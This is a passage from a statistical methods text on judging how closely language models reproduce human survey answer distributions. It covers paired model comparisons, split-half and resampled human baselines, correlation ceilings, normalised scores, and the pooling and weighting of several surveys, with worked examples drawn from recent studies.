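Two models' separate confidence intervals can overlap widely even when the data clearly favour one model. Both scores are computed against the same sample of human responses, so a sample that raises one score often raises the other. A comparison of the models should therefore use a confidence interval for the difference between their scores.

For JSD, the standard error of the difference uses the same method as before, but with the difference between the models' two $g$ values. If the models' shares are $q$ and $r$, each respondent who chose option $i$ gets the value

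$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{\hat p_i+r_i}{\hat p_i+q_i}.$$

The term in $\hat p_i$ alone cancels, so two similar models give values close to zero for every respondent. Suppose the first model has our usual shares of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and the second has 0.38, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.12. Their true JSDs from the evenly split population are 0.0279 and 0.0210, a difference of 0.0069. With 100 respondents, the standard error of this difference depends greatly on the design:

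| Design | Standard error of the difference (nats) |
|---|---|
| Separate respondents for each model, exact probabilities | 0.015 |
| Same respondents, exact probabilities | 0.0016 |
| Same respondents, 100 draws from each model | 0.015 |
| Same respondents, 10,000 draws from each model | 0.0022 |

When both models are scored against the same respondents using exact model probabilities, a typical 95% interval for the difference in scores is 0.004 to 0.010, so the second model is clearly better. The biases of the two scores also cancel almost completely. But estimating the probabilities from 100 draws per model adds back as much noise as using the same respondents removed, because the two models' draws are independent.

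To get the same interval from the bootstrap, the researcher scores both models on each resample and takes the percentiles of the differences, as Chapala and colleagues did for prompts. This works well for the two models above but is less reliable when two models are nearly identical, because the difference then has almost no linear part.

The TV difference between the same two models is 0.02 in almost every sample, because the human share is nearly always below both models' shares for the first option and above both for the fourth. A small change in the human shares therefore changes both TVs by the same amount, and the bootstrap interval for the difference is correctly very narrow.

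Pairing does not remove the TV bias when the human share could fall between the two models' shares. On the earlier yes/no question with 100 respondents, the perfect simulator's average lead over the model with a 0.52 share was 0.003 instead of 0.02. Over thousands of such questions, a paired interval would narrow around the wrong value. The unbiased squared distance gives the right difference on average, so it is safer for comparing two good models over many questions.

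## Human-versus-human comparisons as the standard for a model

Comparing two models shows which one is closer to people, but not whether either is close enough to be useful. Many researchers therefore use the same formula to measure the distance between two groups of people, and check whether the model's distance from people is larger. This works if both distances contain the same amount of sampling noise. In the most common design they don't, which makes the human standard too easy for the model to meet.

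### The split-half distance

The usual method needs no new respondents. The researcher randomly splits the sample into two halves, works out each half's answer shares for a question, and computes the distance between them. Both halves come from the same population, so all of this distance is noise. The researcher repeats the split several times, averages the distances for each question, and then averages over questions.

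For the test sample of 29, 22, 27 and 22 answers, one split might put 18, 8, 14 and 10 in one half and 11, 14, 13 and 12 in the other. The TV between these halves is 0.16. Across splits of the same 100 people, the TV averages 0.138, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Because it varies this much from split to split, a researcher with a single question should average over hundreds of splits, but a couple per question are enough when there are thousands of questions to average over.

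A split of the human sample into halves should keep each respondent's answers and survey weight together. It should also be purely random if the original sample was. Balancing the halves by age or party makes them more alike than two separate samples would be, so the distance between them is too small.

### Matching the sample sizes

In the earlier floor formulas, the noise between samples of $a$ and $b$ people depends on $1/a+1/b$. If we know a model's probabilities exactly, only the human sample of $n$ people adds noise, so the sum is $1/n$. If we instead compare two halves of the human sample, each has $n/2$ people and the sum is $2/n+2/n=4/n$. The floors for TV and $W_1$ grow with the square root of the sum, so they are twice as large for the two halves as for the model, while the JSD floor is four times as large.

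| Comparison | TV or $W_1$, relative to the floor | JSD, relative to the floor | TV, running case | JSD, running case (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model and all $n$ respondents | 1 | 1 | 0.069 | 0.0038 |
| $n$ model draws and all $n$ respondents | 1.41 | 2 | 0.098 | 0.0075 |
| Two separate samples of $n$ respondents | 1.41 | 2 | 0.098 | 0.0075 |
| Two halves of the $n$ respondents | 2 | 4 | 0.138 | 0.015 |
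| An 80/20 split of the $n$ respondents | 2.5 | 6.25 | 0.173 | 0.023 |

A model can be closer to a human sample than the two halves of that sample are to each other and still be wrong. Suppose a model gives shares of 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 when the population splits evenly across the four options. Its true total variation distance (TV) from the population is 0.10. Against samples of 100 people, its TV averages 0.111, while a perfect simulator's would average 0.069. The average split-half distance is 0.138, so using it as the standard would wrongly suggest that the model is better than human.

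Researchers can correct the split-half distance for TV and $W_1$ by halving it if the model's probabilities are exact, or by dividing it by 1.41 if they drew as many model answers as there are respondents. These factors apply to a fixed set of answer options, but not to $W_1$ between embeddings, whose floor may shrink much more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$.

Matching the sample sizes directly is safer for embeddings and works for any distance. The researcher compares one half of the respondents with the other half, then compares the first half with $n/2$ answers drawn from the model. A perfect simulator gets the same average score as the second half of the respondents, so no conversion is necessary. The model's score is noisier, though, because each comparison uses only half the respondents.

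### The Pew study

The Pew study that Rennard and Xypolopoulos published in August 2026 shows how much the choice of reference matters. They tested whether models can answer as people with several traits at once, such as Black Republicans. Their human data came from 15 waves of Pew's American Trends Panel, fielded between 2017 and 2021. Each wave had 67 to 128 questions and 2,524 to 10,221 respondents.

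They calculated the real answers of every group of at least 20 people who shared one, two or three features from seven categories (age, gender, race, income, party, religion and education). This produced 31 profiles with one feature, 405 with two and 1,355 with three. Eight models, from small open ones such as Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then simulated the same groups. The two newest models covered only two waves. The main analysis contains 15.7 million simulated distributions.

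For the human reference, they took every group with at least 40 people, so that each half had at least 20, and randomly split it in half twice. The table compares the split-half distances with the errors of GPT-4o-mini, their main model. The third and last columns show values converted to the floor for an exactly known model.

| Features | Split-half TV | Half of it | GPT-4o-mini's TV | Multiple of split-half TV | Multiple of half of it |
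|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.079 | 0.040 | 0.212 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| Two | 0.120 | 0.060 | 0.238 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Three | 0.147 | 0.074 | 0.269 | 1.8 | 3.7 |

Mistral-7B's errors ranged from 0.329 to 0.356, up to about four times the split-half distance. GPT-4o, which simulated only one- and two-feature groups, did better. Its error was at most 0.188, no more than 1.6 times the split-half distance for two-feature groups. GPT-4o-mini chose "Refused" too often, but leaving out that option lowered its one-feature error only to 0.168, still about twice the split-half distance.

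The groups get smaller with each added feature. On an evenly split four-option question, the three split-half values would correspond to about 305, 133 and 88 people.

The observed split-half distances were only 1–2% above the analytic formula's prediction. This is closer than one might expect, because Rennard and Xypolopoulos also report that survey weights raised the variance by a factor of 1.8 to 2.0 on average, which should increase TV by 34–41% over a formula that uses the raw number of people. Perhaps the prediction already allowed for the weights.

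The choice of reference affects one of their conclusions. They argue that extra features have little effect on model error after accounting for the rising floor, though they warn that TV distances do not subtract exactly. Subtracting the split-half distance from GPT-4o-mini's errors leaves a flat series of 0.133, 0.118 and 0.122, but subtracting half of it leaves about 0.17, 0.18 and 0.20. Even this probably overcorrects, so some of the rise in the raw errors is likely real. That would fit their other findings that real groups become more distinctive with each added feature, and that a model's errors for a two-feature group mostly resemble its errors for one of the features.

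Halving the split-half distance also has a weakness, because it treats the model's answers as exact. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos ran GPT-4o-mini four times on one wave, the TV between two runs averaged about 0.12. If run-to-run errors are roughly normal, a single run is about $0.12/\sqrt2=0.085$ from the model's average answer. A perfect simulator with the same instability would score about 0.09, 0.10 and 0.11 for one, two and three features, and GPT-4o-mini's errors are 2.3 to 2.4 times those values. These scores are a fair reference for someone who will query the model once per question. The halved distances are better for judging the model's underlying distribution, but a researcher who uses them should also average several runs before scoring the model.

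### How a prediction can score below the human reference

In the Pew study, predictions made from real survey data had a lower error than the split-half distance. Rennard and Xypolopoulos made these predictions for each two-feature group to find out whether the models combined features wrongly or had each feature wrong to begin with. For Black Republicans, they added the answer shares of all Black respondents to those of all Republicans and subtracted those of the whole population. They set any negative share to zero and rescaled the rest. The predictions had an average TV of 0.062 from the groups' actual answers, about half the split-half distance of 0.120.

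Most of this is the factor of two again. The prediction comes from large groups, so it has little noise, and its target is the whole two-feature group instead of half of it. The right reference is therefore near 0.060, and 0.062 is not below that. (The right value is probably a little above 0.060, because the predictions also covered groups of 20 to 39 people, which were too small to split.)

The prediction also scores better because it shares respondents with its target. Every Black Republican in the sample also counts toward the figures for Black respondents and for Republicans. If too many of them happen to choose the first option, the shares for both larger groups rise slightly, and the prediction moves in the same direction as its target. Suppose the sample has 3,000 people, with 400 in one of the larger groups, 300 in the other, and 100 in both. About 55% of the small group's sampling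 error then reappears in the prediction. If the adding rule is exactly right and answers are spread evenly over four options, the prediction's average TV is 0.051, compared with 0.069 for a perfect simulator built without data from these respondents.

Cross-fitting removes the overlap by computing the prediction's inputs from one random half of the respondents and scoring the prediction against the other half. The average TV was then 0.106, compared with a split-half distance of 0.134. The prediction still scored lower, so shared noise cannot fully explain the result.

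An exactly correct prediction, scored against half of a group, would average $0.134/\sqrt2=0.095$, so 0.134 is not the lowest score we should expect. The cross-fitted prediction scored slightly worse than 0.095, as expected, because its inputs are noisy and the adding rule is not perfect. It still came out below 0.134 because half of all Republicans is a much bigger group than half of all Black Republicans. The check supports the claim that adding features works well for real people, but it may rest on a single wave, since 0.134 is also the figure Rennard and Xypolopoulos give for two-feature groups in the wave they used for repeat runs.

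### New participants and resampled respondents

A researcher can also recruit a second group of people. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how likely a conclusion was, such as that traffic was worse than usual after a highway accident. They collected ratings from 25 to 30 people for each of 210 items. A new group of 30 participants then rated 30 of the items, and eight reasoning models gave 30 ratings for every item.

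The sample sizes nearly match, so the Wasserstein distance between the two human groups can be compared with the distance between a model and the original group. The models were furthest from the original group on items where people were unsure. The new participants were about equally close to the original group on all items, so noisier ratings for uncertain items can't explain the models' pattern. Using new participants also captures differences between rounds of recruitment, which splitting one sample in half would miss. The drawback is that only one item in seven has a human-versus-human comparison.

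Resampling is a less expensive way to make a human-versus-human comparison. In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2026) simulated whole questionnaires from the European Social Survey and compared them with real ones. For the human reference, they drew 1,000 pairs of samples with replacement from the respondents. Each sample was as large as the one they used to score the model.

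Unlike the bootstrap scores in the previous section, these distances don't include sampling noise twice. Both resamples in a pair vary around the same original sample, so that sample's error cancels. Two full-size resamples therefore differ by about as much as two separate surveys would, and the correct multiple is 1.41 for TV or 2 for JSD.

The average JSD between the paired samples was 0.007. Huang and colleagues compared 28,268 respondents within 144 groups defined by country, gender and age, or about 196 people per group. As a rough check, the sampling formula with six answer options gives $\frac58\left(\frac1{196}+\frac1{196}\right)=0.0064$ nats. Unequal group sizes and survey weights could easily account for the small difference.

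A human reference applies only at the level where it was measured. Huang and colleagues also compared pairs of related answers from the same person, which have 36 possible combinations instead of six. More options should raise the human reference, but it was below 0.001 for these pairs, probably because they pooled all the respondents instead of comparing them within the 144 groups. The formula gives 0.0003 for the pooled sample. Judging a pooled score against 0.007, or a within-group score against 0.001, would be misleading.

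Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, show the effect of mismatched sample sizes. They had 37 models answer a workplace survey in the roles of 100 of its 263 Lithuanian respondents, and combined several kinds of similarity into a score where 1 is perfect. An 80/20 split of the respondents gave a human ceiling of about 0.83. The best model scored 0.81, so it seems to have almost no room to improve.

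However, the smaller part of the split had only 53 people, while each model simulated 100. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė noticed this and added another reference by scoring the real answers of the same 100 people against all 263, which gave 0.89. This reference errs in the opposite direction, making the match look too close, because the 100 people are among the 263.

For a TV score, the sampling formulas imply that the 80/20 split gives a distance about 31% larger than a sample of 100 new people would, and that the overlapping comparison gives one about 33% smaller. The combined score includes correlations and other statistics, so these percentages do not apply to it, but the directions of the differences should.

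Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, include the human comparison in the score itself. They treat each person's answers to 100 questions as a point and measure the distance from each human respondent to the nearest simulated one. They then divide the 95th percentile of these distances by the 95th percentile of the distances from each human to the nearest other human. A ratio of one means that the simulated people cover the real ones as well as another human sample would. The groups must be the same size here too, because a larger simulated group would have closer neighbours just by being larger. On the World Values Survey, six models had ratios between 1.20 and 1.28.

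### Splitting annotators

Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, studied the upper limit on how well any classifier could predict the emotion that a random annotator would assign to a text. If annotators disagree, the lowest possible error rate for that text is one minus the share of the most common label.

Suppose annotators are equally likely to call a text "joy" or "anger", so half of all predictions must be wrong. With three annotators, the winning label gets all three votes a quarter of the time and two votes otherwise, so its share averages 0.75. The estimated error limit is therefore 0.25, half its true value, because the estimate uses the same votes to choose the winning label and to measure its share.

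Inoshita's solution is to split each text's annotators into two groups, one to choose the best label and the other to test it. In this example, a label chosen by two annotators agrees with the third half the time, which is correct on average. But with about three annotators per text, the split leaves very little data in each group.

The main dataset, GoEmotions, has 3.41 annotators per text. The apparently unavoidable share of a classifier's error ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on how Inoshita estimated the limit. A value above 100% means that the classifier's error was lower than the estimated minimum. Inoshita treats a clear case of this as a warning that the limit is wrong, that test labels have leaked, or that the error and the limit measure different things, rather than as evidence of superhuman performance. The same rule would be sensible for models that score below a human distance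 floor.

### Correlation ceilings

Some studies report the correlation between model and human averages across many items instead of a distance. Noise lowers a correlation, so the correlation between two groups of people serves as a ceiling. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) asked 21 models to list properties of abstract concepts such as justice, then compared the kinds of property with those that people list. The best models reached correlations of 0.37 and 0.33 in two experiments, while two independent groups of people would reach 0.97 and 0.91. On a task with explicit ratings, the best model reached 0.76 and the human ceiling was about 0.89.

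A correlation between two half-samples also needs a size conversion, but not by a factor of two. Let $T$ be the variance of the true averages across items and $E$ the noise variance in an average from the full sample. Half-samples have noise variance $2E$, so their correlation is $r=T/(T+2E)$. Two full-size samples would have a correlation of $T/(T+E)$, which works out as

$$r_{\text{full}}=\frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

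This is the Spearman–Brown formula. A noiseless perfect model would correlate even more strongly with the full-sample averages, at $\sqrt{r_{\text{full}}}$, because only the human side of the comparison is noisy. If the half-samples correlate at 0.80, the full-size value is 0.89 and the perfect model's is 0.94. A model at 0.85 would score higher than the half-samples but lower than the perfect model.

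None of this changes the main finding of Chlapanis and colleagues, because 0.37 is far from any of these ceilings. But it could matter for the rating task. If 0.89 is the uncorrected correlation between two half-groups, a perfect model would reach 0.97, and the best model would fall short by 0.21 instead of 0.13.

A distance floor depends on the number of respondents and how they answer each item. A correlation ceiling also depends on how much the items differ, so it can be low even for a large sample if people rate all the items about the same. A model near its correlation ceiling might still be far above its distance floor, because a model that rates every item 10 points too high has a perfect correlation with the human ratings but a large distance from them.

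### Scores between a baseline and the floor

Distances from different surveys are easier to compare on a common scale. A popular choice is

$$S=\frac{\text{baseline}-\text{model}}{\text{baseline}-\text{floor}},$$

where each term is a measured distance. A model scores 0 if it is no better than the baseline and 1 if it reaches the floor. SIMBENCH's rescaled TV, described in the first section, has this form with a flat guess as the baseline and a floor of zero.

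Huang and colleagues use the same formula to report how much of the gap to human resampling their method closes. On single questions, the average JSD was 0.075 for an untrained model and 0.024 for their method. With a floor of 0.007, their method closed 74% of the gap. This percentage depends heavily on the baseline. They also tested a model trained to answer the questions in a fixed order, which had a JSD of 0.044. With that model as the baseline, their method closes about 54% of the gap.

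Using a split-half distance as the floor can push the score above 1. In the running case, the model with shares of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 can serve as the baseline, with an average TV of 0.205. The better model from earlier in this section has an average TV of 0.111. It scores 0.69 with the correct floor of 0.069 but 1.4 with the split-half distance of 0.138, which would wrongly suggest that it exceeds human performance by 40%.

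The score is unstable when the baseline is close to the floor, because the difference between them is the denominator. On an evenly split yes/no question with 100 respondents, a baseline that is 2 points off has an average TV of 0.043, against a floor of 0.040. A model that is 5 points off averages 0.058, so it scores about −5. In a single survey, noise can easily change the sign of the denominator.

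When such scores are averaged over questions, a few with small denominators can dominate the average. Suppose a second question has a baseline of 0.240, a model distance of 0.090 and the same floor, which gives a score of 0.75. The two scores average about −2. Averaging the baseline, model and floor distances first and then computing one score gives 0.67, which describes the model much better.

Even with stable denominators, the score does not measure the share of the true error that a model has removed. On the same yes/no question, a baseline 10 points off averages 0.101 and a model 5 points off averages 0.058. The score is 0.70, although the model has removed only half the error. The unbiased squared distance avoids the problem because its floor is zero on average. The model's squared error is then a quarter of the baseline's, and the square root of that ratio is one half, which is correct.

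### Whether the human reference is a bound

Researchers disagree about whether a human reference sets a limit on the best possible model's score. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė describe their split-sample ceiling as the most that a perfect model could realistically reach with their sample size, and Rennard and Xypolopoulos call the noise floor irreducible. Huang and colleagues say their resampling reference is not an attainable universal lower bound. Inoshita cites 2022 simulations by Richie and colleagues showing that agreement between annotators does not limit how well a model can do.

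A question where 80% of people say yes illustrates Richie's result. Two random people agree 68% of the time, while a model that always says yes agrees with a random person 80% of the time. The model scores higher because it never departs from the majority, whereas either person in a human pair might. Similarly, both half-samples in a split-half distance are noisy, while comparing an exact model with a human sample involves noise only in the human sample.

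Once the sample sizes match, a model can reach the floor in principle, because the floor is the average score of a model with the right answer shares. Whether a real model can reach it from a question and a description of the respondents has to be tested. Huang and colleagues infer that the human reference is unattainable because their method remains above it, but one method's failure can't establish that. They have better evidence that the reference isn't a lower bound. When they gave their method answer shares derived from the test respondents themselves, its JSD dropped to 0.0024, about a third of the human reference, because those shares included the sampling noise as well as the real opinions.

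A model with no access to the respondents can also average slightly below the TV floor. Suppose 1% of people would answer "yes" to a yes/no question, and a survey asks 20 of them. A model that correctly gives "yes" 1% has an average TV of 0.016. A model that gives "yes" 0% has an average TV of 0.010, because nobody says yes in 82% of samples. Matching the typical sample lowers a model's average TV, and the typical small sample contains no rare answers. This can't happen with squared distance, whose average is always lowest for the true shares.

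A score far above a matched floor shows that the model is wrong, but a score below it may have causes such as chance, overlapping respondents, unequal sample sizes or rare answers.

### Equivalence or too few respondents

A score that matches the human reference may only mean that the survey was too small to reveal a difference between the model and humans. The table shows average TVs for the evenly split four-option question. Model A's shares are 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20, and model B's are 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

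| Respondents | Perfect simulator | Model A (true TV 0.10) | Model B (true TV 0.20) | Two half-samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

With 20 respondents, both models look closer to people than people are to each other, but with 1,000 respondents neither does. The models are the same in every row, so a claim of human-level performance based on split halves can depend entirely on how many people answered. The matched floor is a stricter standard, but with 20 respondents model A is still only 0.02 above a perfect simulator.

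Significance tests have the same limitation. Kamath and colleagues compared their original and new participants with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which measure the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and found no significant differences. With about 30 people in each group, the test rejects at the 5% level only if that gap is at least roughly 0.35. The result is compatible with good reproducibility, but the correlation of 0.98 between the two groups' average ratings is better evidence for it. On its own, the lack of a significant difference would be weak evidence of reproducibility for any single item.

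The choice of statistic can also hide a difference. Kumagae and Kaneko included a simple generator that draws each answer independently from the real answer shares, so a simulated person's answer to one question is unrelated to their answer to the next. Yet on an overall measure, the generator matched the human correlations between questions about as well as one half of the human data matched the other. Noise may be the reason, because with about 100 people in a group, a correlation between two questions has a standard error of around 0.1, which may be as large as many of the real correlations. Their nearest-neighbour ratio did separate the generator from people, with values of 1.16 on the World Values Survey and 1.25 on the American National Election Studies.

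To claim equivalence, a researcher must set the largest acceptable difference in advance and then show that the data rule out anything larger. The test sample cannot do this for a strict limit, because its confidence interval for total variation distance (TV) extends to 0.19. The data are therefore compatible with a model that would have to change nearly a fifth of its answers to match the human distribution.

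Many questions together can support a much stronger claim. In the running case, the unbiased squared distance of a perfect simulator has a standard deviation of 0.006 per question. Over 500 questions with separate respondents, the 95% interval for its average would typically have an upper end near 0.0005, equivalent to an error of about one percentage point per option. That would be good evidence that the model is close to people on average, though it could still be well off on some questions.

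## Pooling several human samples

When one survey has too few respondents, a researcher can combine several surveys that asked the same question. The extra respondents reduce sampling noise. But each survey uses its own panel, recruitment method, and dates, and may word the question or order the options slightly differently. Interviewing more people in each survey does not reduce the differences these choices cause.

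### The variance of a pooled share

Imagine that each survey could interview everyone its methods can reach. The yes shares would still differ from survey to survey, and the variance of these shares is the between-sample variance, $\tau^2$. Suppose $S$ surveys of equal size interview $N$ people in total, and the surveys' true shares vary independently around the population share $p$. The variance of the pooled share is then approximately

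$$\frac{\tau^2}{S}+\frac{p(1-p)}{N}.$$

More people reduce only the second term, and the first falls only with more surveys.

In this section's main example, four surveys each put an evenly split yes/no question to 500 people. The between-sample standard deviation $\tau$ is 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The first term is 0.0016/4 = 0.0004 and the second is 0.25/2,000 = 0.000125, so the variance is 0.000525. A simple random sample of about 476 people would have the same variance, so the pool of 2,000 people has an effective sample size of about 476.

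| Surveys | People per survey | Total people | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 145 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 270 |
| 4 | 500 | 2,000 | 476 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 1,220 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 606 |

Sampling ten times as many people in the same four surveys raises the effective sample size only from 476 to 606, and no number of additional people can raise it above 625.

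### Random splits and held-out samples

If the researcher splits the pooled file into random halves, ignoring which survey each person came from, the TV between the halves is about 0.018 on average. The TV between a new survey of 500 people and the pool would be about 0.041. The random split leaves out most of this difference because each half contains people from all four surveys in roughly equal numbers, so the differences between surveys cancel.

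To reveal these differences, the researcher holds out one whole sample, pools the others, and computes the distance between the held-out sample and the pool. The researcher repeats this for each sample and averages the distances. The held-out sample must not be part of the pool. With four equal samples, including it would reduce every distance by exactly a quarter.

| Comparison | Average TV, $\tau=0.04$ | Average TV if the surveys did not differ |
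|---|---|---|
| Two random halves of the pooled file | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| One sample and the other three pooled | 0.042 | 0.021 |
| A new survey of 500 and the pool | 0.041 | 0.020 |
| Perfect simulator and the pool | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| Perfect simulator and one sample | 0.037 | 0.018 |

The halving rule for split-half distances now gives a floor that is too low. It halves 0.018 to 0.009, but a perfect simulator's average distance from this pool is 0.018.

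The leave-one-sample-out distance of 0.042 is a suitable human reference when the model is scored against the same held-out samples one at a time. A model that averages less than 0.042 predicts a new survey better than the other three surveys do. This reference is slightly too easy to beat, because three surveys estimate the population less precisely than a perfect simulator would. For TV and $W_1$ with equal samples, multiplying the reference by $\sqrt{(S-1)/S}$ corrects this and gives the 0.037 in the last row.

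We can also estimate the between-sample variance directly. It is the variance of the sample shares minus the part that sampling noise explains:

$$\hat\tau^2=\frac{1}{S-1}\sum_s(\hat p_s-\bar p)^2-\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of people per survey and $\bar p$ is the pooled share. If the four surveys find yes shares of 0.45, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.55, the first term is 0.00193 and the second is 0.0005. The estimate of $\tau$ is the square root of the difference, 0.038.

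A held-out sample is informative only if it differs from the rest the way a new survey would. Rennard and Xypolopoulos left out each of their 15 Pew waves in turn, and no main result moved by more than 0.2 percentage points, so the results do not depend on any one wave's questions. But all the waves come from the same panel, and two waves share 60% of their respondents on average, so we can learn little from this check about how another pollster's panel would have answered.

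### How much real surveys differ

In *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, a Pew Research Center study, Mercer and Lau (2023) compared six samples of about 5,000 US adults each. They gave all six the same questionnaire in June and July 2021 and weighted them in the same way. Three samples came from probability panels, which recruit from random samples of postal addresses. The other three were opt-in samples, whose members volunteer through advertisements, reward sites and similar routes.

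They compared the answers with 28 official benchmarks, such as the share of adults on food stamps. The average absolute error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. These figures measure distance from the benchmark, but the report also lists every sample's signed error, from which the between-sample variance follows. For the 13 benchmarks that consist of a single percentage, the typical standard deviations (from the average variance) are:

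| Samples | Standard deviation (points) | After removing sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| Three probability panels | 1.8 | 1.6–1.7 |
| Three opt-in samples | 2.2 | 2.0–2.1 |
| All six | 3.9 | 3.8–3.9 |

The ranges allow for extra noise from the survey weights. The 0.04 in the worked example is therefore realistic for a researcher who mixes both types of sample, but too pessimistic for one who pools similar panels. Even so, if an evenly split question varied as much as these benchmarks, the 15,000 people in the three probability panels would provide only as much information as a little over 2,000 independent respondents.

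About four-fifths of the variation among the six samples is between the two types, so pooling all six is closer to having two independent sources than six. The variance formula would understate the variance because it assumes that the surveys' errors are independent.

Errors that all the samples share are worse, because comparing the samples cannot reveal them. Official turnout in the 2020 presidential election was 66.2% of eligible voters, and the three probability panels overestimated it by 8.9, 7.6 and 8.2 points. Their leave-one-out distance is only 0.007, about what sampling noise alone would produce. A simulator with the correct turnout would still score 0.082 against the pooled panels, and the researcher would conclude that it was badly wrong.

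Weighting did not fix this, even though the weights took voter registration and volunteering into account. Mercer and Lau attribute much of the error in the opt-in samples to "bogus respondents" who usually answer yes whatever the question. About 8% of opt-in respondents said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, compared with 1% on the probability panels. Weighting by age or ethnicity is unlikely to correct for such people, because they may well misreport those too. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) likewise points out that the usual methods for making opt-in samples representative assume accurate answers.

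Differences between sources can be much larger for some groups than for the whole population. On the 25 benchmarks available for subgroups, the opt-in samples had an average error of 11.2 points for adults under 30 and 2.6 points for those aged 65 and over. The probability panels had an error of 3.6 points for adults under 30. A value of $\tau$ from the full samples may therefore be much too low for a comparison of young people.

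Human distributions can differ by date and by how the population is defined, even without sampling noise. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, compared a million synthetic Korean personas with official population counts by sex, age group and province. The TV was 0.0075 against the January 2025 register and 0.0181 against the April 2026 register. The official distribution moved by 0.0160 in those 15 months. Two versions of the 2024 census, with and without foreign residents, differed by 0.0131. These statistics cover tens of millions of adults, so larger counts would not bring them closer together. But they measure demographics, not opinions, so they are at best a rough guide to how fast answers to an opinion question change.

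### Survey weights and effective sample size

Even a single sample can be worth fewer people than it contains. Pollsters give more weight to respondents from groups that are underrepresented in the sample, and a few heavily weighted people can then move the result a lot. Kish's effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted people would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

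where $w_i$ is the weight of respondent $i$. If 50 people have a weight of 1 and 50 have a weight of 3, the formula gives $200^2/500=80$. The ratio $n/n_{\text{eff}}$, here 1.25, is the design effect.

In the Pew data of Rennard and Xypolopoulos, the design effect is 1.8 to 2.0, so 100 respondents give an effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ of only 50 to 56. In the running example of four evenly chosen options, this raises the TV floor from 0.069 to 0.093–0.098 and the JSD floor from 0.0038 to about 0.007 nats. The researcher can replace $n$ with $n_{\text{eff}}$ in all the floor formulas. The correction in the unbiased squared distance becomes $(1-\sum_i\hat p_i^2)/(n_{\text{eff}}-1)$.

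Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the answers. Apart from caution, the only reason to weight is that they are related, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ is only an approximation. It accounts for the precision lost to unequal weights, but not for between-sample variance or any bias that the weights fail to remove.

Weighting changes the distribution being estimated as well as the noise in the estimate. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that weighted and unweighted answers differed by an average TV of 0.029 for the whole population, 0.040 for groups defined by one feature and 0.053 for groups defined by two. Some of this difference is noise, because even weights unrelated to the answers would move the shares by about 95% as much as sampling error does if the design effect were 1.9. With four equally popular options, that would produce a TV of only about 0.013 for a wave of 2,500 people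 and 0.006 for a wave of 10,000. Most of the 0.029 is therefore probably a real correction, and using unweighted answers to avoid the design effect would be a mistake. Noise could explain much more of the difference in the smaller groups.

A pooled file needs a second set of weights to determine how much each survey counts. If survey $s$ makes up a fraction $a_s$ of the pool, the between-sample term in the variance becomes $\tau^2\sum_s a_s^2$. Joining a survey of 5,000 people and one of 200 without reweighting gives the first 96% of the weight, which makes this term as large as it would be with about 1.08 equally weighted surveys. With $\tau=0.04$ and an evenly split question, the joined file has an effective sample size of 163. Giving the small survey 37% of the weight raises this to 239. The best weights are proportional to $1/(\tau^2+p(1-p)/n_s)$, where $n_s$ is the survey's size, so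 they are nearly equal when differences between surveys are much larger than sampling error. Before joining the files, the researcher should rescale the respondents' weights so that each survey's total matches its intended fraction.

### Pool first or score first

With several samples, the researcher can pool the answers and compute one distance, or compute a distance to each sample and average the results. TV is convex, so the second number is always at least as large when both calculations use the same weights:

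$$\mathrm{TV}\Big(\frac1S\sum_s\hat p_s,\;q\Big)\;\le\;\frac1S\sum_s\mathrm{TV}(\hat p_s,q).$$

The same is true for $W_1$ and JSD. For the four surveys with yes shares of 0.45, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.55, a model with a yes share of 0.50 scores 0 against the pool but averages 0.035 against the separate surveys. The two scores are equal when the surveys' yes shares are all above or all below the model's.

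The Jensen–Shannon distance is again an exception. Suppose nobody says yes in one survey, 10% say yes in another, and the model gives yes a probability of zero. The model's distance to the pooled sample is 0.133, but the average of its distances to the two separate surveys is 0.095.

When all the surveys sample the same population, distance to the pool is the better measure of whether the model matches that population, because pooling lets the surveys' separate errors cancel. The average distance to the individual surveys shows how far the model is likely to be from a single survey of the same kind. It is also the natural choice when the samples come from different populations, such as countries, and the model should fit each one.

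Measuring a model's distance from the pooled surveys, rather than averaging its distances from each survey, can change which model ranks first. Suppose three surveys find a yes share of 0.50 and a fourth finds 0.70, so the pooled share is 0.55. A model with a yes share of 0.55 has a distance of 0 from the pool and an average distance of 0.075 from the surveys. A model with a yes share of 0.50 scores 0.05 on both, so it ranks second on the pooled distance and first on the average distance. On a yes/no question, the pooled distance favours a model near the surveys' mean, while the average distance favours one near their median.

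Squared distance avoids this conflict, because

$$\frac1S\sum_s D^2(\hat p_s,q)=D^2(\bar p,q)+\frac1S\sum_s D^2(\hat p_s,\bar p).$$

The last term does not involve the model, so both orders of calculation rank models with fixed answer distributions identically.

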